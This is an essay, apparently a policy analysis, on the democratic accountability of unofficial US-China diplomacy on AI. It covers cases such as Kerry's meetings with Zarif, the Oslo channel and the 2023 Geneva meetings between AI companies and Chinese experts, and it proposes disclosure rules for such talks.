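When Beijing suspended military talks in 2022, the Biden administration wanted to resume them. The delegates who carried its ideas were helping an elected government pursue a goal it had already chosen, so voters lost nothing. But the delegates needed to know that the government wanted the talks to resume soon. A president may wait some months before trying to restore talks so that the other side has to ask first, and professors arriving with proposals could undermine that strategy. Delegates can ask the government about its timing before they leave, as many American delegates do.

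Outsiders who make up for an unintended lack of time or expertise among officials do not override anyone. Founders Pledge argues that a government with such help should make better decisions, partly because outsiders may disrupt groupthink among officials. But a shortage can be deliberate, since Congress decides how much the State Department can spend on specialists and a president can dismiss the ones it has. If an administration closed its office for AI diplomacy because it thought the work pointless, professors who took over the work would be getting around that decision, even if they thought they were only helping.

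### When a government refuses or a law forbids

When a government refuses to negotiate, it restricts its own officials, but a professor at Stanford doesn't have to cancel her trip to Beijing. How much her trip interferes with the policy depends on the reason for the refusal. If the president thinks talks with China are a waste of time, unofficial talks interfere very little. But if he is withholding contact as pressure, because Beijing wants the recognition that comes with a meeting, each prominent American who attends gives Beijing some of that recognition. The professor can still argue at home that he is wrong, but by going to Beijing she weakens a policy that he has the authority to make.

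Getting around a legal prohibition is more serious, because a legislature has normally debated and voted on it. Since 2011 the US Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with the Chinese government without special approval. An American astronomer can still visit Beijing at her own expense. But if a NASA manager who favors cooperation asked her to settle the details of a joint mission while she was there, he would be using a private citizen to do what Congress had refused to fund. An official request usually strengthens a messenger's claim to be authorized, but here it makes things worse, because the official is evading the body that is supposed to control him. The same would be true if an American official encouraged a delegate to give a Chinese laboratory technical data covered by export controls, even to make its models safer.

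### Hedging against an election

Founders Pledge lists "hedging against political change" among its reasons for funding unofficial talks. Its analyst imagines that official and unofficial talks on a dangerous technology make good progress in the two years before a presidential election, which the president then loses to someone with no interest in cooperating with a rival state. The technology keeps advancing, so cooperation is still needed. The unofficial dialogue continues and takes in some of the appointees who have just lost their jobs. When their party returns to office four years later, its diplomats do not have to start over. The analyst compares this to a shadow cabinet and to the "government-in-waiting" that partisan think tanks assemble in Washington.

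The argument depends on four assumptions: the problem cannot wait for the next change of government, broken relationships are slow to rebuild, private people can maintain them, and doing so does no great harm to the government of the day. The second is easy to believe. If two delegations need two years of meetings before they speak frankly, a president who starts from nothing spends half a term reaching that point. Unofficial talks are also a cheap hedge. Founders Pledge puts the usual cost of a session at $100,000 to $300,000, so two sessions a year through a four-year presidency would cost between $0.8 million and $2.4 million.

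The democratic objection is to the last assumption. Voters have removed a president, but some of his former staff use private foundation money to keep his policy going through unofficial talks until their party can resume it.

Defenders can reply that this is what an opposition does. Conservatives did much the same before the 2024 election, when the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, drew up a program and a list of possible staff for the next Republican president. The comparison with a shadow cabinet is weaker, because voters elect shadow ministers to parliament and their party can drop them. The Democratic Party does not appoint the American delegates to an AI dialogue.

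Defenders can also say that elections rarely decide such questions. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI but did not mention an AI dialogue with Beijing. Trump voters may have wanted lighter regulation, but it would be a stretch to say they voted against a meeting in Geneva. By the same reasoning, nobody voted for the Geneva meeting in 2020. Presidents have the authority to decide such things because they hold the office, whether or not the subject came up in the campaign.

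A third reply is that the hedge gives future voters more options, since they can elect a government that wants talks and get them quickly. This is the best of the three, but it gives the rival government the option of waiting. Suppose the present administration asks Beijing to accept ten inspections a year, and Beijing expects a friendlier successor to ask for four. If Beijing thinks a change of government is as likely as not, the average demand it would face after waiting is seven, which is a good reason to refuse ten now. A former official who expects to return to office and talks about what his party would accept gives Chinese officials much better information than the American polls they can already read. Heritage's planners did not include a foreign government in their discussions.

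Founders Pledge recognizes part of this problem. It notes that some dialogues seem to lean slightly liberal and recommends including right-leaning participants or making the group bipartisan, partly because Republican presidents have found it easier to get treaties through the Senate. It also says organizers must be very clear that they are unofficial and should keep informing their own governments. As a historical example, it describes a 1967 meeting in Prague where a Czech participant in Pugwash told Henry Kissinger that the Soviets feared an American opening to China. Kissinger's preferred candidate, Nelson Rockefeller, lost the Republican nomination to Richard Nixon, who made Kissinger his national security adviser anyway. Founders Pledge doubts that the Prague conversation was decisive. But the example is easier to defend than the argument, because what Kissinger learned was available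 to whoever won, rather than keeping one party's policy ready for its return to power.

### Kerry and the Iranian foreign minister

John Kerry negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as Obama's secretary of state. After leaving office, he met his former Iranian counterpart, Mohammad Javad Zarif, "three or four times", as he told a radio interviewer in September 2018, and they discussed the agreement. President Trump, who had withdrawn from the agreement that May, accused Kerry of "illegal meetings" and wrote that Kerry had told the Iranians to wait out his administration. Mike Pompeo, by then secretary of state, also accused Kerry of telling Iran to wait but left the legal question to others, according to the Associated Press article *Pompeo accuses John Kerry of ‘actively undermining’ U.S. policy on Iran* (2018). Federal prosecutors in New York and Maryland declined to charge Kerry,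 according to a letter from the Senate Judiciary Committee (2022).

Kerry denied coaching the Iranians. He told CNN that he had not met with any of them since the withdrawal, Radio Farda reported. If so, the United States was still a party to the agreement when he and Zarif discussed saving it, though Trump had been threatening for months to leave. Good Morning America reported that the meetings took place while Rex Tillerson was secretary of state, but The Boston Globe had reported in May that one took place at the United Nations in April, after Trump had dismissed Tillerson.

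The Hill's *Kerry* (2018) reported that Kerry's spokesman also said Kerry had told Pompeo what he learned in a long phone call, and that "no secrets were kept from this administration". Pompeo took office in late April, so the call probably came after the meetings and informed the administration without giving it a chance to object beforehand.

The hardest question is what Kerry told Zarif about the future. Kerry had precedent for private conversations, since other former secretaries of state had held them, and he compared himself to Kissinger. Jim Phillips of the Heritage Foundation told The Daily Signal that, to his knowledge, no former secretary had undermined a succeeding administration to this degree. Kerry was doing what track two delegates do if he asked Zarif what Iran might accept and reported the answer, but he was helping a foreign government resist an elected one if he advised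 Iran to hold out for a Democratic president. Outsiders cannot tell which he did, because only the participants heard the conversations.

The case also bears on whether private contacts can preserve a policy. After Joe Biden won the 2020 election, his administration spent more than a year trying to restore the agreement. By then Iran was enriching uranium far beyond the agreement's limits and had elected a new president, and the talks failed. The old relationships had survived, but Iran no longer wanted the same deal. Voters who chose Biden got much less from the hedge than they would have in Founders Pledge's scenario.

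### Oslo and a parliament that voted last

Founders Pledge cites a more successful example, the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Through the 1970s and 1980s, the Harvard psychologist Herbert Kelman held private workshops for influential Israelis and Palestinians while every Israeli government refused to deal with the PLO. Some participants later became negotiators, and many observers credit the workshops with laying the groundwork for the accords. Founders Pledge admits that self-promotion makes such claims hard to judge. Still, Israelis voted between these workshops and the change in policy, electing Yitzhak Rabin's Labor Party in 1992. Rabin had campaigned on reaching an agreement on Palestinian self-rule within months, though not with the PLO.

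The Oslo channel began when Israeli law still forbade contact with PLO officials. Yair Hirschfeld, an Israeli academic, met the PLO's Ahmed Qurei in London in December 1992, and by most accounts Yossi Beilin, the deputy foreign minister, knew about the meeting. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, repealed the ban on 19 January 1993, and Hirschfeld and a colleague began talks with Qurei in Norway the next day.

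A court had sent the peace activist Abie Nathan to prison for meeting the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat. Nathan broke the law openly so that Israelis could argue about it. Hirschfeld broke the same law in secret, and a member of the government that was supposed to enforce it let him. Many people now think the ban was foolish. Even if that justified breaking it, Nathan's way of doing so left the public with more control.

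Rabin learned of the talks in February and allowed them to continue. In May the foreign ministry sent its director general, and from then on the Oslo talks were official but still secret. Israel's delegation to the public peace talks in Washington did not know about them. Israel and the PLO recognized each other in September and signed the accord at the White House on the 13th. The Knesset debated the accord only after the signing, and on 23 September approved the government's policy by 61 votes to 50, with 8 abstentions.

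The Knesset could have said no, but its members were judging a finished text that their foreign minister, Shimon Peres, had already signed in front of the American president, and a refusal would have brought down the government. They could not send the negotiators back for better terms on Jerusalem or settlements, both of which the text postponed. The private academics were not solely to blame, since Rabin and his ministers chose the secrecy and the timing once they were in charge of the talks.

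### How talks abroad change what is acceptable at home

The American political scientist Robert Putnam offered a way to analyze this in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He argued that a negotiator plays a game on two levels, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home who have to accept the result. Putnam called the agreements that would win enough support at home a country's "win-set". Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

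Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating over how many days' notice each will give before one of its companies releases a model that can attack infrastructure. American senators count each day of notice as a loss of one point, because it slows American firms, and having no agreement as a loss of ten points, so they will accept up to ten days. Beijing insists on at least fourteen, so no deal is possible.

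A dialogue can create an overlap by changing what senators believe about notice. If its experts show that companies can use the time to repair faults, so that each day actually does half a unit of harm, senators will accept up to twenty days for a reason they can check. Alternatively, the dialogue might publish a joint text, signed by famous scientists, that Beijing immediately endorses. If the embarrassment of refusing raises the harm of having no agreement to twenty units, senators will again accept up to twenty days, but their opinion of notice won't have improved. Both routes could lead to the same treaty, but only the first persuades anyone that the treaty is good.

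Putnam's main example was the 1978 Bonn economic summit, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. He argued that neither would have done so without the summit, and that each could only because some people in its own government already wanted to. An unofficial dialogue can help such a minority by showing that the other country would go along. The minority then wins an argument at home with foreign help, which is legitimate as long as the people who make the final decision know where the help came from.

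Putnam also drew on the economist Thomas Schelling's older idea that a narrow win-set strengthens a negotiator. An American negotiator who can truthfully say that the Senate will accept no more than ten days has a good reason not to concede eleven. If a well-connected scholar tells Chinese counterparts that the Senate would probably accept twenty, the negotiator loses that advantage, perhaps without knowing it. This can happen even if the scholar is honest and favors a treaty.

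### The Trump administration and the sceptics

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalled in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the official AI dialogue. He said their approach was "far more laissez-faire" and they didn't seem very interested. Sullivan was defending his own project, but the official record of 2025 fits his account. IDAIS scientists still met in Shanghai that July, and the digital economy group met in Beijing in October.

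Up to this point, events followed Founders Pledge's scenario rather closely. The Trump administration took office with little interest in the dialogue, while former Biden officials such as Colin Kahl continued to take part in unofficial talks. But the scenario involved four years and a change of party, and the Trump administration reversed itself after about sixteen months. The same newspaper report attributes the reversal to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, US officials told reporters that they wanted to "open up a conversation" and see whether to set up a channel on AI, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026).

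Unofficial talks may have made the reversal easier by keeping Chinese experts in practice. Scott Singer convenes track two dialogues at the Carnegie Endowment, so he had an incentive to credit them, but *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) gave more weight to developments in China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had run its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said the results resembled his company's.

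The administration's interest has limits. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. In November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. Treasury Secretary Bessent described American laboratories' lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. He also played down earlier differences between his department and Commerce over chip restrictions. The administration seems to tolerate the unofficial groups, but this does not extend to their proposals. Bessent gave a speech that month to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs one of the groups, yet Commerce has now tightened the same controls that group asked Washington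 to narrow in 2025.

After the May summit, Semafor asked senators about AI talks with China. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported them, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, thought they would probably involve theft of intellectual property. The senators were discussing official talks, but Blumenthal's worry applies more strongly to unofficial ones, where no government security officer has to approve what an American company's engineer says.

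Harding's *Xi Comes to Washington* (Heritage Foundation, 2026) urged officials to remain sceptical that guardrails nobody can enforce or verify would constrain Beijing. This is a reasonable objection to a weak agreement, but less so to a technical dialogue about verification, which might eventually help resolve the problem. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, argued for a narrow dialogue combined with heavy pressure. McGuire led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, so former Biden officials are not a single camp waiting to restore one policy. Singer also rejects any deal that trades looser chip controls for Chinese safety commitments.

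Harding also described how Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American researcher on Southeast Asia, soon after the May summit, while he was at an academic conference that the Chinese government had invited him to. In August the State Department declared his detention wrongful. An American who goes to China for unofficial talks has no authority to commit her government to anything, but if Beijing detains her, Washington has to decide what it will give up to get her back. Harding warns that concessions for one prisoner encourage governments to take more. Her trip can therefore weaken her government's position even if she says nothing political.

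Some of these fears may already be reducing attendance. A commentator in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* said in May that it was becoming harder to get senior Western figures to talk directly with China about AI, though a positive signal from the summit could change that. If senior people will attend only when the president approves, unofficial talks are least available under the kind of president they are meant to hedge against. Founders Pledge concedes that some administrations might make talks with China hard to hold at all.

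### Three tests

The cases suggest three questions to ask about any unofficial talk. Would the government object if it knew about the talk? Does the talk work against current policy? Can elected bodies still reject the result?

| Case | Would the government object? | Against current policy? | Can elected bodies refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas floated for the military talks, 2022–2023 | No, the White House supplied them | No | Yes, easily |
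| Kerry and Zarif, before May 2018 | Almost certainly | Disputed: the agreement was in force, but the president wanted out | Yes, and Trump did |
| Oslo, January to May 1993 | Beilin approved; Rabin, once told, allowed it | Yes, against the refusal to deal with the PLO | Yes, but at a high price by the time of the vote |
| AI safety talks, 2025 | Probably not; it was uninterested | No clear policy to oppose | Yes |
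| Unofficial requests to loosen chip controls | Probably, to the request | Yes | Yes, and the administration tightened them |

Participants can improve on the first question by telling the government about the talk and seeing whether it objects, since those who only imagine its answer will tend to imagine a convenient one. But officials in the same government can disagree, as Beilin's position in Rabin's government shows, so approval from the most sympathetic one proves little. The test is also too strict if any objection is enough to stop the talk. A president who disliked all contact with China could then silence a computer scientist presenting a paper on shutdown tests, even though she uses none of his powers. His objection should count heavily against a former official who is discussing terms, but hardly at all against the scientist.

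The second question identifies the worst cases only if it is narrow, because all opposition works against current policy, including a senator's speech. In 2025 it was also hard to say what the policy on AI safety talks was. It helps to ask which government the delegate is trying to influence, a distinction the Logan Act also makes. The digital economy group's published request on chip controls was ordinary dissent that Washington was free to ignore, but privately advising Beijing on how to resist the controls would go beyond that.

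The third question matters most, because it protects voters even when the participants are careless or partisan. Putnam's analysis shows that a body can keep its formal right to refuse while it becomes harder to do so, so the question should also cover how early the body gets a say and whether it can change the text or only reject it. It should also specify which body. After the midterm elections of November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that Democrats now had "the gavel and the purse" in Congress while the executive branch still controlled foreign policy. An understanding between Trump and Xi on testing AI models would have the consent of one elected person, and a Congress that opposed it might have nothing to vote on except the budget.

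Companies can fall outside the test. Semafor noted a New York Times report that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos. Most American voters would probably have approved, but the company made the decision. If a less cautious firm had said yes at a private meeting, elected officials might have learned of it only after the Chinese researchers had begun using its model.

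## Secrecy, disclosure and ways to make the talks answerable

People need to know that an unofficial talk is taking place before they can ask whether a government would object to it or whether elected bodies can still refuse its results. All the AI dialogues keep something from the public, and most keep back only who said what. In 2023, however, staff of three Western AI companies met Chinese experts twice without the public's knowledge.

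### What confidentiality buys and what it costs

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, contains some of the most detailed advice to organizers. Heide now directs the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. The report recommends the Chatham House Rule, under which an engineer can admit that her company's shutdown tests are poor without having the admission published under her name. The rule also keeps useful proposals from failing because of who made them. For example, American senators might reject a deadline for reporting accidents if they knew a Beijing professor had suggested it.

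Privacy also makes it easier for people to drop an idea. A delegate who suggests that companies report accidents within a day may later decide that a week is more realistic. If she had made the suggestion in public, she would have to defend it or explain why she changed her mind.

Chinese participants need the Party's permission to attend and have to report back, so the authorities who could punish them already know about the meeting. Keeping the meeting secret therefore does little to protect them. A rule against attributing remarks does help, because a superior may overlook a frank remark in a private report but feel obliged to react once a foreign newspaper prints it.

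Guest and colleagues admit that confidentiality "may reduce accountability in significant and harmful ways", though they think it worthwhile for talks between technical experts. One problem is that outsiders cannot correct a mistaken account. For example, a delegate might mishear and tell a minister that the Chinese side accepted ten weeks of testing, while the participants who know better have promised not to reveal who said what.

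Scientists have sometimes chosen more openness. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and they invited journalists. Paul Berg, the main organizer, thought this protected the conference from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists" whose conclusions everybody else had to live with. The US National Institutes of Health adopted the conference's recommendations. Openness was somewhat easier at Asilomar than it would be in talks between Western and Chinese participants, since nearly everyone there came from the United States and friendly countries. But organizers who address their conclusions to every state in the world, as IDAIS does, need the kind of legitimacy Berg wanted.

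### Secret content and secret existence

Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, treated this conflict as a general dilemma for democratic governments. Citizens need to know what officials are doing, but some things citizens want done would fail if everybody knew about them. One way out is to keep the content of a secret private while disclosing that the secret exists. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* calls this "second order publicity about first order secrecy", and *Democratic Secrecy* has become a standard reference for the idea. Under this principle, delegates to a dialogue could keep their conversation private as long as the public knew that the dialogue existed, that its sessions were private, and why.

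The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations meets this standard when it announces that its digital economy sessions are off the record. Readers who object can write to the committee, ask a member of Congress to look into it, or decide not to trust the results.

The law professor David Pozen develops the distinction further in *Deep Secrecy* (2010), taking the terms "deep" and "shallow" from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. In his example, a boss's closed meeting about an employee's performance is a shallow secret if she knows it was held but not what anyone said, and a deep one if she has no idea it was held. Unless she knows about the meeting, she can't try to find out what was said, however vigilant she is. Pozen thinks state secrets are seldom wholly deep or wholly shallow, so he measures depth by how many people know a secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and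 when they learn it.

The second measure, what kind of people know, can matter more than how many know. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few White House officials. If several Justice Department lawyers learn of it, the number of people who know hardly changes, but the lawyers may well object, because their job is to enforce the law. By the same reasoning, telling one person with reason to doubt a dialogue does more for the public than telling ten more people who all favor it.

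These writers are concerned with governments, and a professor has no general duty to tell the public whom she meets. But their argument also covers private talks meant to shape public decisions, and it applies directly to officials who know of such talks and say nothing.

A delegate might prefer the simpler test of asking herself whether she could defend the conversation if it were published. Immanuel Kant similarly held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle could not be made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this test is hypothetical and can leave room for actual secrecy. People who only imagine the public's reaction can also imagine a favorable one. The philosopher David Luban argues that officials are more likely to adopt policies that could withstand publicity if they expect publicity.

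### The company meetings in Geneva

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization that specializes in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the meetings. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, later said he saw a chance to bring together the key American and Chinese actors and wanted to underscore the risks and opportunities of AI models shared worldwide.

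The participants discussed misinformation, threats to social cohesion, investment in safety research, technical cooperation and policy proposals. According to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024), ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. These three companies had the most to lose from a common standard in China. Google DeepMind, one of the leading Western laboratories, received a briefing but did not attend.

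The public learned of all this on 11 January 2024, when the Financial Times published an account based on several people with knowledge of the talks. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, an unnamed negotiator told the Financial Times that the organizers had briefed officials of the White House and of the British and Chinese governments beforehand. Firstpost reported that the meetings "received support" from these governments. The difference matters because a government that supports a meeting shares responsibility for it, while one that has only been told about it can disown it. Both claims rest on the word of an anonymous participant.

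By Pozen's measures, the secret was fairly deep. Outsiders had no reason to suspect a series of policy meetings led by a professional mediator, though anyone could have guessed that OpenAI's researchers sometimes talk to Chinese colleagues. The people who knew were mostly participants, their employers and executive-branch officials from three governments. The press accounts mention no legislator among them, so OpenAI's competitor Google DeepMind may well have known more than Congress.

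The public learned of the talks too late to assess their influence. The participants say the talks affected discussions around the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in July 2023 and the British summit that November. They may be overstating this, since they gain from the claim, but if it is true, the talks' ideas reached two official events before anyone outside could ask where they came from.

One attendee told the Financial Times that nobody could set international standards on AI safety without agreement among this group, and that if its members agreed, "it makes it much easier to bring the others along". This is plausible, but it would mean a few companies and institutes settling a standard first and then presenting it to everyone else, which is why the existence of the meetings was a matter of public concern.

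American reactions concentrated on the secrecy and on China. Cohen (2024), in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, a story for the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, reported the same facts as the Financial Times in more hostile language, such as "covert diplomatic discussions", "CCP-backed Tsinghua University" and "so-called misinformation". Cohen also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that same July. Trivium China, a consultancy, was more relaxed in its newsletter item *Subbing in industry* (2024), wondering whether companies and experts could do what governments could not. Neither outlet could say much about the merits of the companies' discussions. Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond to Cohen's questions, and Firstpost reported that the companies and Tsinghua declined to comment.

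An open meeting can attract as much hostility as a closed one. On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, hosted a panel on the dangers of AI with leading American scientists and Chinese colleagues, who joined online. The 75-minute panel went out live from the Capitol, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Responsible Statecraft reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that Americans should not partner with the Chinese Communist Party in such discussions (*Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts, ignites backlash*).

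Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists could sit down with scientists, according to *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (Semafor, 2026). *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that about two weeks later Bessent was in Beijing, describing the two governments' own discussions of AI guardrails. Bessent could correctly answer that official talks differ from a panel in the Capitol. Because Sanders acted openly, his critics knew what he had done, he had to defend it, and voters in Vermont can hold it against him.

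### Four disclosure practices

The organizers of the main dialogues have settled on quite different amounts of disclosure.

| Talks | Public knowledge that they exist | Names | Published results | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company meetings, Geneva, 2023 | None until January 2024 | Companies, Tsinghua and the convener, through the press | None from the organizers | Absent from press accounts |
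| Brookings and Tsinghua | Little for the first few years, open since | Organizers and some delegates | Glossary, points of agreement, commentaries | Named by Brookings |
| IDAIS | Open | Everyone who signs | Signed statement after private debate | Mostly visible in donors' grant lists |
| National Committee, October 2025 | Open | All 24 delegates | Joint text with recommendations | Absent from the joint text |

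The Brookings dialogue was at first almost as secretive as the Geneva talks, but it has become more open and has evidently survived the change. It now names its funders and publishes more of its conclusions, including a 2026 report on AI risks from non-state actors that Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites as progress.

The National Committee's list is the most complete, with 16 Chinese and 8 American delegates and an affiliation for each. It shows that five of the eight Americans worked with investment firms, an insurer, a consultancy or a technology trade association. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association and an executive of NSIG, a maker of silicon wafers. The two delegations together recommended narrower chip controls and joint projects in the United States, such as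 Chinese batteries to power AI data centers. These may be good ideas, but because the affiliations are public, readers can ask who would profit from them.

Even this list omits that the American leader, Dennis Blair, was director of national intelligence under President Obama, and describes him as a visiting professor at the University of North Carolina. The text also includes what "both sides agreed" but no dissenting views. Still, publication let voters see the recommendation that the two countries build contacts and frameworks "that survive political transitions", which some of them will dislike. Nobody could have objected if the delegates had recommended this to officials privately.

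### The remedies

Publishing participants and funders would turn a deep secret into a shallow one, but some people would stay away. Guest and colleagues suggest naming only those for whom publicity does more good than harm, and saying openly that others attended. This is sensible, but organizers could abuse it by, for example, naming eight respected professors and leaving out twelve company employees. Publishing the number of unnamed participants and the kinds of institution they come from could prevent this. These disclosures would go to the public and the press, which can damage a reputation but cannot summon anyone. The paperwork would be light. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that the Beijing organization Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. If each met twice a year, they would produce 24 short notices a year.

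**Notifying the executive** is already customary. Guest and colleagues think organizers neither could nor should hide participants' identities from governments. Notice lets officials warn delegates that a proposal would undercut a negotiation, and it gives American delegates some protection from prosecution under the Logan Act. Organizers should not need permission, however, because that would let a president choose his own critics. The weakness of notice is that officials can keep the information to themselves, as they apparently did in 2023, leaving voters no better informed.

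**Briefing legislators of both parties** addresses that weakness, because a congressional committee comes closest to a forum in Bovens's sense. It can ask questions, hold a hearing and withhold money from an agency that relies on the talks. Pozen recommends consultation between Congress and the executive as a remedy for deep secrecy in government. Including both parties also makes it harder for a party that is out of office to use a dialogue to keep its policy alive.

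Briefing committee members risks leaks and hostile hearings like those that Pugwash faced. If each person briefed has a 2 percent chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 15 percent with eight people and 55 percent with forty. This is a reason to brief a few senior members rather than whole committees. A leak also does less harm if the public already knows that the dialogue exists, so briefings work better combined with the first remedy.

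Rotating and widening invitations would bring in people who might object to a proposal before it leaves the talks. The drawback is that rotation would weaken the relationships that Guest and colleagues say repeated meetings build. But if each delegation had ten members and replaced three every year, 49 of the 100 possible pairs of one American and one Chinese delegate would have met at the previous year's dialogue, which may be enough familiarity for frank talk.

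Widening the range of participants is hard. Guest and colleagues want people with varied opinions of the other country who will also "engage constructively", but organizers can easily use the second criterion to exclude the sceptics whom the first would admit. Including more countries would also help, although of the ten that produce the most AI research, all but India are the United States, China or clear American allies. Official talks are not necessarily broader, since "intergovernmental" generally means that companies and civil society are not invited, as R. David Edelman remarked on the Brookings podcast. Rotating participants improves the advice but does not make the advisers accountable, because a more varied group does not answer to anybody new.

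Conflict-of-interest rules for company staff must take into account that these people often know the most. Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment about official talks, wanted the US government to draw on developers' expertise while staying aware of their interests. In a private dialogue, nobody watches for those interests unless the organizer does. Company delegates could declare which proposals would help or hurt their employer, and let others draft any rule that would bind their competitors. They should not use the talks to make bargains about releasing or delaying products. Their declarations should go to the other delegates when they are made and to the public with the final text. These rules might lead some companies to send junior staff or nobody, which would be a loss on questions that only their engineers can answer.

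**A written statement that nobody can commit a government** takes almost no effort. Chinese delegates who are used to speaking with permission may not believe Americans who say they speak only for themselves. Putting the statement at the top of every agenda and published text would help them, and would help readers in Washington who suspect freelance diplomacy. Guest and colleagues add that people lose trust in one another when they overestimate each other's influence. Company staff can sometimes commit their company, so for talks like those in Geneva the statement should also say that no firm will make commitments there.

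### Limits on sensitive topics

Some information should not be shared in the talks, however well the organizers disclose the rest. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* distinguishes two dangers. Proliferation means spreading knowledge of how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (civilian and military) capabilities. Unintended capabilities disclosure means revealing how capable a country's or developer's existing systems are. An engineer who complained that her company had to write harder hacking tests because its newest model passed all the old ones would reveal what the model can do without explaining how to build it.

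The IAPS list of safer topics includes lessons from pre-release risk assessments, experience with regulation, red lines, ways catastrophic accidents could happen, and safety methods that do little to make models more capable. It allows technical detail about testing whether a system could evade human oversight. For other evaluations, it suggests discussing how to govern them. Singer gives similar advice for the official talks. He would exclude specialized knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology, where it could increase the risks.

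Guest and colleagues recommend written guidelines against sharing technical specifics, careful vetting, and perhaps leaving out researchers who work on the most advanced models. They do not want to exaggerate the danger, because anyone eager to share such knowledge can already publish it or present it at a conference. They also advise against dwelling on military uses, which encourages people to think in terms of winning and losing. That advice does not apply to every dialogue, since the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue has dealt almost entirely with military uses since 2019. But Brookings works with security experts, while Guest and colleagues had AI researchers in mind.

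Organizers can also build an agenda from published documents. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. (Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum.) Such an agenda reveals little confidential information, and outsiders can check it against the same documents. But organizers who choose only topics where the two countries already agree will skip privacy, the topic on which ordinary users might most want someone to object.

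### The Geneva meetings under these rules

If the Shaikh Group had adopted all of this before the October 2023 meeting, it would have posted a page some weeks ahead naming the month, city, companies, Chinese institutions, subjects and funders. It would also have given the number of participants it was not naming, and stated that nobody at the meeting could commit a government and that no company would make promises.

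The White House would have received the same briefing as before, and so would the chair and the senior opposition member of one committee in each house of Congress. Republicans then chaired the House committees and Democrats the Senate ones, so neither party could have kept the information to itself. The American companies' staff would have told the other participants that their employers had just made voluntary commitments to the White House and might gain if foreign rivals had to accept similar ones. Guidelines would have barred discussion of model details. Afterwards the organizers would have published two or three pages listing the proposals discussed, without speakers' names, and identifying those they had passed to officials preparing the British summit in November.

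A legislator could then have asked the administration before the summit whether any part of its position came from the Geneva talks, and could have called OpenAI's or Anthropic's executives to explain their part. The Chinese participants would not have had to answer to any such body. Voters would still have had no say in who went, and nearly all of the conversation would have stayed private.

One of the companies might have refused to attend on these terms, which would have been a loss if the meetings reduced the danger. But a little evidence suggests that publicity was tolerable. When the Financial Times exposed the talks, a negotiator told the newspaper that more were planned, and the Chinese embassy in London said that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance.

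Nobody can currently force an organizer to follow such rules. Foundations could make them a condition of their grants, which would cover most of the dialogues but not companies that pay their own way. Officials have more leverage over those companies. Delegates go to Geneva partly to report to governments afterwards, and a government could decline to hear from delegates to any dialogue that its organizers had not announced beforehand.
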